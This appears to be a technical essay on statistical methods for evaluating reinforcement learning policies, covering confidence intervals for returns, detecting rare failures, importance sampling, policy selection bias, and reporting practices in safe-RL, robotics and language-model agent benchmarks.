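Every sound method for estimating a mean needs some limit on the outcomes. Budde and colleagues show why with an outcome that has probability τ and value v ÷ τ. It adds v to the mean however small τ is, and no finite number of episodes can rule it out. Suppose an accident happens once in a million trips and reduces that trip's return by 100 million. It lowers the mean return by 100 per trip, but an evaluator who runs 10,000 trips has only a 1% chance of seeing it. *Near Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* traces the general result, that no method works without such a limit, to Bahadur and Savage in 1956.

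The normal interval does not require a known range of returns, and it can fail badly as a result. Budde and colleagues built a small Markov chain in which a rare outcome with a large reward determines the mean. With 500 runs and an outcome that occurs about once in 1,000, the 95% interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time. The probability that all 500 runs miss the rare outcome is about 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so 39% is the coverage we would expect if the interval fails whenever that happens.

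A probability always lies between 0 and 1, but the evaluator has to derive the range of a return from the rewards. In Racetrack, the return lies between −50 and 100. If every step earns between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 limits the return to 100. A limit on the number of steps also bounds the return. Gros and colleagues assume no bounds on the returns of their simulated robots, so only unsound intervals are available for those returns.

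Without discounting or a step limit, a range may exist in theory but be useless. Budde and colleagues derive a cut-off beyond which long episodes hardly affect the mean. This cut-off exceeds 100 million steps even for a five-state chain with no transition probability below 0.05. They therefore recommend a guaranteed lower bound on the mean when rewards cannot be negative. In their experiments, running ten times as many episodes shrank the gap between this bound and the true mean by a factor of 2.6 on average.

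Their preferred method for a fixed number of episodes is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW). It bounds the whole distribution of returns at once. For every value x, the true share of returns at or below x differs from the observed share by at most

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ (2n))

with confidence 1 − δ. This band requires only independent episodes. To get an upper limit on the mean, the evaluator replaces the lowest share Δ of the observed returns with the highest possible return, and for a lower limit replaces the highest share with the lowest possible return. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

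In the computer game Breakout, Gros and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and found a mean score of 25.81, with a DKW interval from 24.84 to 37.54. The interval extends much further above the mean than below it because the highest possible score is 864, and 10,000 games are too few to rule out that the agent occasionally reaches it. Here Δ is 0.0136, and if that share of games had scored 864, the mean would have been almost 12 points higher.

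The band also gives intervals for quantiles and tail averages, from the same episodes and at the same confidence level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) added these to their tool in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*. In one of their examples, 100 simulations gave a mean of 13.11 with an interval from 10.08 to infinity, because the tool had no upper limit for the reward. The 30% quantile was 10, with an interval from 9 to 11. But the band gives a useful lower limit for a quantile only if Δ is smaller than the quantile's level, so a useful lower limit on the return in the worst 0.1% of episodes takes more than 1.8 million episodes.

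The methods compare as follows for a failure rate of 0.001 and an error of 0.0001 at 95% confidence:

| Method | Assumes, besides independent episodes | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | many failures and many successes in the sample | 384,000 |
| Clopper-Pearson | yes-or-no outcomes, number of episodes fixed in advance | slightly more |
| Empirical Bernstein | known range, number fixed in advance (EBStop removes this condition) | 1.05 million |
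| Hoeffding | known range, number fixed in advance | 184 million |
| DKW, used for the mean | known range, number fixed in advance | 184 million |

### Seeing a crash or seeing the mean move

If a policy that should never crash does so once in 1,000 episodes on average, an evaluator who counts crashes has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 2,995 episodes. The calculation is the same as for a record with no crashes, and a single crash proves that the policy can crash.

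With the usual Racetrack rewards and no discounting, these crashes lower the mean return by 0.15. Suppose a bonus for speed gives the return a standard deviation of 15. Measuring the mean to within 0.15 then takes

n = (1.96 × 15 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 38,000 episodes

Even this sample would reveal the drop only about half the time, because the measured drop is as likely to be below 0.15 as above it. Detecting it with 95% probability takes about 130,000 episodes, even if the evaluator already knows exactly what the mean would be without crashes.

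Comparing 2,995 episodes with 38,000 slightly exaggerates the difference, because seeing one crash is easier than measuring a rate. Measuring the crash rate to within 0.001, which corresponds to 0.15 points of return, takes about 3,800 episodes, still only a tenth of the number needed for the mean return. The mean takes more episodes because returns also vary for reasons unrelated to crashes. If every successful trip earned exactly 100, the return would have a standard deviation of only 4.7, and the two measurements would need the same number of episodes. The recorded returns may well show the crashes too, since a return of −50 is easy to spot in a list, and that evidence is lost only when the evaluator averages the returns.

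A sound interval for the mean return takes even more episodes. Hoeffding's bound requires 1.8 million for an error of 0.15 when returns range from −50 to 100. Newer methods that allow stopping at any time need fewer, but the number still depends on the range. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) proves a minimum for one such method, which is about 7,400 episodes for this range and error, even if every episode has the same return. A harsher crash penalty widens the range and raises these numbers, but does not change how many episodes it takes to see a crash.

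### Making rare failures more common

In a simulator, unlike in the real world, an evaluator can use importance sampling to measure a rare failure in fewer episodes. The evaluator changes the simulator's probabilities so that failures happen more often. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each failure by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that episode in the original simulator divided by its probability in the altered one.

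The slow Racetrack car crashes only if five attempts to brake fail in a row, which has probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. Estimating this probability with a 10% relative error takes 1.2 million ordinary episodes. If the evaluator raises each attempt's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the car crashes in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of episodes. Each crash then counts as (0.2 ÷ 0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.00098 instead of 1, so the average is still 0.00032, but about 790 episodes give the same precision.

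The evaluator has to know the original probabilities, control the simulator's randomness, and have a good idea of how failures happen. Every route to failure must remain possible in the altered simulator. If a change makes one kind of crash common but another 100 times rarer, each crash of the rarer kind counts 100 times as much, and most samples will contain none. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the evaluator can't tell this from the data. The weights may also have no upper limit. Budde and colleagues point out that outcomes in rare-event simulation may be unbounded, depending on the method. Estimating a probability then has the same problem as estimating a mean return without a known range.

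Importance splitting divides the path to a failure into stages without changing the simulator's probabilities. When an episode reaches the next stage, the simulator saves its state and starts several new runs from there, each with fresh randomness. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from one stage to the next. For the braking car, each failed attempt is a stage with probability 0.2. About 7,700 short runs per stage, or 38,000 in total, estimate the failure probability with a 10% relative error.

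The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its state and a way to tell how close an episode is to failing. It helps little if failures come without warning, in a single step. It doesn't work if the only randomness is in the starting position, because all copies of a run then continue identically.

### Testing the decisive states

Pranger and colleagues use the transition probabilities instead of sampling episodes. Their method needs a complete MDP and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The tester queries the policy for its action in a few states and uses a model checker to calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic safety probability for every state. For states not yet queried, the tester assumes that the policy takes the safest action when calculating the optimistic probability and the most dangerous action when calculating the pessimistic one.

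For the toy car, the probability of never crashing lies between 0.9, if it always drives fast, and 1, if it always waits, and one query to the policy determines the exact value. In larger models, the method ranks states by how much the choice of action there can change the optimistic probability. It queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, removes the actions the policy did not choose, and recalculates both probabilities. A state counts as safe once its pessimistic probability reaches the required level, and as unsafe once its optimistic probability falls below that level.

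The team first tried this on a MiniGrid task with lava surrounded by slippery tiles, where the policy must never enter the lava. The task has 196 states, one for each cell and direction. After 33 queries, the method had proved the policy safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. When the team queried states in random order instead, they had to query nearly all of them.

Drone controllers in a model with 25,517 states had to avoid collisions with probability at least 0.95. The controllers for the three calmer wind settings met this requirement from every state where it was possible. Those for the two windiest settings failed from some states where a better controller could have met it, 15 states in one setting and 775 in the other. At one wind setting, testing took about 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds with random queries.

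For the computer game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, the team grouped similar states and tested only a fifth of each group. A group failed if any tested state failed, and passed otherwise. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but a passing group may still contain untested states from which the skier crashes. Without grouping, the results are proofs about the model, so they need no confidence interval, but they do not apply to policies that choose actions at random.

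### Comparing policies and choosing the best

Telling two low failure rates apart takes more episodes than showing that either is low. If one policy fails in 0.1% of episodes and another in 0.2%, an evaluator needs about 23,500 episodes of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both policies from the same starting states and with the same random events can reduce this number, because both then face the same hard episodes.

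With more than two policies, the evaluator also has to account for the number of intervals, as with the cells of a heat map. To be 95% confident that 500 intervals are all correct, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 500. With Hoeffding's bound and a margin of error of 0.01, this raises the number of episodes per interval from 18,445 to about 49,500. The increase is only a factor of 2.7 because the number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the permitted chance of error. Mnih and colleagues describe a race that uses the same idea to find the best of several options. It runs all candidates in turn and drops one as soon as its interval lies entirely below another's, so clearly inferior policies use few episodes.

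Choosing the best policy by its test results makes those results too optimistic. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a network during training, each of which fails in 0.1% of episodes, and tests each version in 1,000 episodes. Each has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so it is almost certain that at least one will show none. If the team picks that one and applies the 3 ÷ n rule, it will report a failure rate below 0.3%, which is true here. But if all 20 versions failed in 0.4% of episodes, there would be a 31% chance that at least one showed no failures and the team made the same report, which would then be false, even though the rule is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

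Dividing the 5% among the 20 versions fixes this and raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to 6 ÷ n. The team can also test the chosen version on new episodes and ignore the old ones, in which case the 3 ÷ n limit applies.

Teams often choose a version by its average return during training. Another problem with this is that the policy is still exploring and changing, and each point on the training curve averages few episodes. Gros and colleagues evaluated policies separately after every training step on Racetrack and a MiniGrid task. The version at the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best version, which came from a different point in training. They looked for cases where the training curve and the evaluations nearly agreed, and found them only rarely. Evaluating after every step is impractical for most projects, and the highest of many such results overestimates performance,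 so an unbiased estimate requires evaluating that version again on new episodes.

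## What published evaluations report and what they leave out

Most reinforcement learning papers present their results as learning curves, which plot the average return of recent training episodes against the number of training steps. In their *PyDSMC* paper, Gros and colleagues point out that even the papers behind some of the best-known algorithms, such as DQN, PPO and SAC, typically assess their agents this way. They argue from well-known examples and do not count how many papers do this.

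### Learning curves as evidence

Some papers show the curve from a single training run, smoothed with a sliding average and often without any measure of uncertainty. Others average the curves from several runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. These papers usually shade the area around the average to show the standard deviation, a 95% interval, or the range from the lowest run to the highest.

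Gros and colleagues evaluated policies separately during training and found that the peak of the learning curve did not show which version of a policy was best. The curve was also a poor measure of performance, mostly lying outside the 95% interval from the separate evaluations on Racetrack, a MiniGrid task and Half Cheetah. The range between the lowest and highest runs was no better.

Some of this mismatch is expected, because an interval across ten runs describes the average run and need not contain the best run's result. But the curves also mostly did not match the average of the separate evaluations, which is the fairer comparison.

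Exploration alone can make a policy's success rate during training much lower than its success rate without exploration. Suppose a policy passes 20 dangerous spots on each trip and never crashes when it doesn't explore. If random exploration makes it crash at each spot with probability 0.02, only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of its training episodes succeed. The training curve therefore measures the policy with exploration, which nobody intends to use. It still shows how quickly an algorithm learns, which is often what the paper is about.

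Researchers have known for years that a few runs are weak evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two influential studies. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained several algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, changing only the random seed, and some of the learning curves did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues studied comparisons based on five runs per task in a set of Atari games. When they compared the scores without uncertainty intervals, a change with no real effect looked like an improvement about half the time, as one would expect if any higher average counts as progress. When they took the uncertainty into account, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

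Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest. It makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but it can hide failures. If six of eight runs produce policies that reach the goal with probability 0.9 and the other two produce policies that never reach it, the interquartile mean is 0.9 and the ordinary mean is 0.675.

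The recent textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises authors to measure test results under fixed conditions and report them, with their uncertainty, in a final table separate from the learning curves. For safety-critical tasks, it also recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures.

### Average cost in safety benchmarks

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning report a cost alongside the return. In Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, simulated robots incur a cost, typically 1 per step, when they enter a hazard or break a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a much faster benchmark built on the same principles. Its authors call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, and they describe a limit on expected cost as the most common setting in practical work.

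A mean cost of 25 can describe very different policies:

| | Every episode costs 25 | One episode in 40 costs 1,000, the rest nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 2.5% |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 25 | 250 |

Episodes in Safety-Gymnasium last up to 1,000 steps, so a cost of 1,000 can mean that the robot was in violation for an entire episode. Whether one such episode is worse than 25 violations in every episode depends on the type of harm. If the cost represents wear on a machine, the damage adds up and the mean is the right measure. If it represents time spent on a pavement full of people, most users would want to know about the one episode.

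The mean is also hard to estimate when the cost is concentrated in a few episodes. About 60% of 128-episode samples contain three or fewer of the 1,000-cost episodes. Even with three, the measured mean is only 23.4, so the policy would usually pass the test, although its true mean is exactly at the limit.

Formal guarantees for such methods are easy to misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its policies keep the expected cost within the limit. The probability refers to the randomness of learning, so single episodes can exceed the limit even when the guarantee holds.

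Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much this matters. They tested finished policies for 100 episodes each and compared the mean cost with the average cost of the ten worst episodes, using the usual limit of 25 for both. In their two main comparisons, only three combinations of algorithm and navigation task met the limit on average:

| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
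|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

CPO and SAC-Lagrangian limit the expected cost, while Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC to penalise bad outcomes more strongly. For CPO, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for 13.9 of the mean cost of 19, and the other episodes have an average cost of about 5.7. On PointPush1, nearly all of the cost comes from the worst tenth.

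None of the three policies achieved much. Other algorithms had returns of about 25 on PointGoal1, and a return of 0 on PointPush1 suggests that the robot hardly did its task. A policy can have a low mean cost because it does very little, like the car that always waits, so a low mean cost is hard to interpret without a measure of success.

All the other navigation results exceeded the limit on average too, so the mean was enough to show the violations. On tasks where simulated robots have to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods earned high returns while keeping both the mean and the worst tenth within the limit. The tail figures are also rough, since each comes from ten episodes per policy and, in most cases, three training runs.

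A few recent papers report additional measures. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of episodes that exceed the limit and how much they exceed it by on average. For the policy with one bad episode in 40, these would be 2.5% and 975. It measures both during training, however, so exploration affects them as it does a learning curve. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) plots a "safe goal rate" as well as the average cost, and states that these rates are not directly comparable between layouts with different safe areas.

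### Papers that report probabilities directly

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that an expected cost spreads the danger of a single state over the whole trajectory. They trained their own method and two earlier ones, with 100 random seeds each, on two small tasks, a 25-cell grid with three hazards and a simplified Safety-Gymnasium task with 169 safe states. For each trained policy, they used the transition probabilities to compute how likely it was to reach the goal or a hazard first within 60 decisions.

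The paper's method had a violation probability of exactly zero in both tasks, while the earlier methods had high violation probabilities and lower goal probabilities. These other values appear only in charts. In every state, the policy can choose a "Shield" mode that blocks moves into a hazard, so any policy that always uses this mode has a violation probability of zero. The earlier methods had the same option, so the experiment tests whether a method learns to use it.

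Lin and colleagues also report the expected cost, counting 1 for each decision until the episode ends. A policy can keep this cost low by crashing early, as with any per-step cost, but the violation probability would reveal the crashes.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) report each trained policy's mean reward and its probability of an unsafe episode. They computed the probability with PRISM but had to estimate the reward from 1,000 episodes, because PRISM does not support a mix of positive and negative rewards. Their shield is a program that blocks an action if the risk over the next steps would be too high.

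In one of their tasks, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. Later checkpoints are riskier. The results, averaged over 100 training runs, depend on how far ahead the shield looks:

| Look-ahead | Mean reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
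| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Here the ranking by reward is the reverse of the ranking by safety. The Saarland experiments found no such reversal, though they measured goal probability rather than violation probability. In another task, when the shield's lookahead was at least 100 steps, the mean reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12 and the probability of an unsafe episode fell from 40.1% to 0.

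The reversal may come partly from how the team counted rewards. Agents lost points during training for entering an unsafe state, but the paper's reward plots leave out this penalty, and the tables probably do too. Subtracting 13 points for each unsafe episode would be enough to rank the policy with a 50-step shield above the unshielded one. Still, the unshielded agents almost always ended up in the well, even though they had trained with a strong penalty.

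Other researchers put the probability into the training objective. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that achieve safety "only on average". Like Belzner and Wirsing, they instead limit the probability that any violation occurs, in their case up to a fixed horizon.

### Success rates of robots and language-model agents

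Robotics papers usually report a success rate, which is an estimate of goal probability. The main weakness is the small number of trials, because each one takes time on a physical robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%, at 95% confidence. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

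Many published comparisons use far fewer episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and reports a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. It therefore reports totals over all tasks and recommends at least 100 episodes for comparing policies on a single task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) also uses 10 trials and lists the confidence interval for every possible result. The interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes and 24% to 76% for five. These are Wilson intervals, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for ten successes starts slightly lower, at 69%.

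*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that even RoboArena, which compares robot policies in thousands of runs at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The survey also warns that if a paper claims a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, so 100 grasps of five new objects are a sample of five.

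A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that gives up in 10% of trials and one that knocks over a cup of coffee in 10% of trials both score 90%. *Physical AI* lists failure modes among the details that robotics papers report inadequately, along with trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria and uncertainty.

Evaluations of language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on a computer, usually report the share of tasks the agent completes on a single try. More and more benchmarks also report how often it succeeds on every one of several tries. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single tries and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all 20. For Kimi-K3, the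 figures were 57.37% and 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% on all 20 tries. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of k successes in a row is pᵏ, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes. An agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would succeed 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time, so Claude Opus 5 must be very reliable on about half of the tasks and much less reliable on the rest. On the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fall by a factor of two to three when an agent has to succeed on all three tries instead of at least one.

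### Records and requirements in AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for collecting evidence that a trained policy is safe enough to use. The developers write the safety requirements before training. They also write a training plan and a test plan, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see.

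The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with enough energy for 250 steps. Its probability of reaching its destination must be at least 0.6, its probability of hitting an obstacle must be at most 0.1, and it can spend no more than 20 steps per trip in unsafe zones. For every training episode, the developers record the total reward, whether the vehicle reached its destination and how long it took, any collisions, and the time in unsafe zones.

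After training, the developers ran 1,000 test trips. The verification team ran 500 trips from random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trips to estimate a simplified Markov chain, which it checked with PRISM.

| | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
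| Hits the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but not near the obstacle, and they send it back to an earlier stage. An average over random starts would have hidden this weakness.

The results support the first half of that conclusion less well than the paper suggests. The paper gives no intervals, and 602 successes in 1,000 trips are compatible with a goal probability anywhere from 57% to 63%. If the true value is 60.4%, an 80% chance of confirming that it is above 60% would require about 93,000 trips. The model-checked 60.4% is also uncertain because it rests on estimates from 5,000 trips. The 57.6% near the obstacle has an interval from 51% to 64%, so it is not clearly below 60%.

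The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each trip, but the teams compared it with an average. The mean can be 15.94 steps even if many trips exceed 20, so these results cannot show that the vehicle meets the requirement. The share of trips over the limit would show whether it does, and the developers' records already contain that figure.

The paper also contains two errors that a reader can catch only because it publishes its formulas and trial counts. The printed formulas swap the labels for goal and collision, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of trips. The collision rate of 7.56% is also impossible for 1,000 trips, because it would mean 75.6 collisions.

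### An example report

The following report describes an invented policy for a Racetrack map. All intervals are at 95% confidence.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Racetrack, each acceleration fails with probability 0.1, car starts at rest on a random free cell |
| Horizon | 200 steps |
| Test | 10,000 new episodes, exploration off |
| Goal probability | 96.2% (95.8% to 96.6%) |
| Violation probability (crash) | 3.1% (2.8% to 3.5%) |
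| Timeout probability | 0.7% (0.5% to 0.9%) |
| Reward function | 100 for the goal, −50 for a crash, 0 otherwise, no shaping |
| Mean return, γ = 0.99 | 63.1 (62.7 to 63.6) |
| Mean return, undiscounted | 94.7 (94.1 to 95.2) |
| Worst of 20 starting regions | hairpin before the goal: goal probability 71% (68% to 74%, adjusted for 20 regions), from 2,000 episodes per region |
| Training runs | 10, with final goal probabilities from 41% to 97% |
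| Choice of policy | highest goal probability among 50 saved versions (5 per run) in 1,000 validation episodes each |
| Validation score of the chosen policy | 97.6%, not used as a result |

The return alone would not show that the car fails on more than a quarter of its trips from the hairpin, or that one of the ten training runs produced a policy that usually fails. The validation score is higher than the final result because the team picked the highest of 50 scores. A reader who considers a crash 20 times as bad as a timeout can apply that weighting to the table without new experiments.

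Such a report takes little time to produce with a fast simulator. The example takes 100,000 episodes, half of them for choosing the policy. Gros and colleagues ran 249,000 MiniGrid episodes in about 45 minutes on a 24-core machine, and at that speed the example would take 18 minutes. Their 10,000 episodes of Breakout, which runs more slowly, took more than ten hours. Ten training runs usually need far more computation than the tests, and a team that has the resources for only one run should report that.

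On a physical robot, 10,000 two-minute trials would take two weeks of continuous operation. *Physical AI* describes a test that checks results as they come in and stops early, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which give credit for partial progress. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which establishing a difference takes 80 trials with success rates but 18 with graded scores. However, graded scores can hide failures, as shaped rewards can.

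Some tasks, such as Half Cheetah, have no goal or unsafe state, so somebody has to decide what counts as failure. For these tasks, the distribution of returns may be more informative than an invented success criterion.

A longer report also gives authors more results to choose from when they write the abstract. They can guard against this by naming the main measure before the final test, as the verification plan in AMLAS-RL does.

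The intervals in the example cover only chance variation between simulated episodes, not errors in the simulator, such as a road less slippery than the real one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses this by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones to get an interval for the real success rate.
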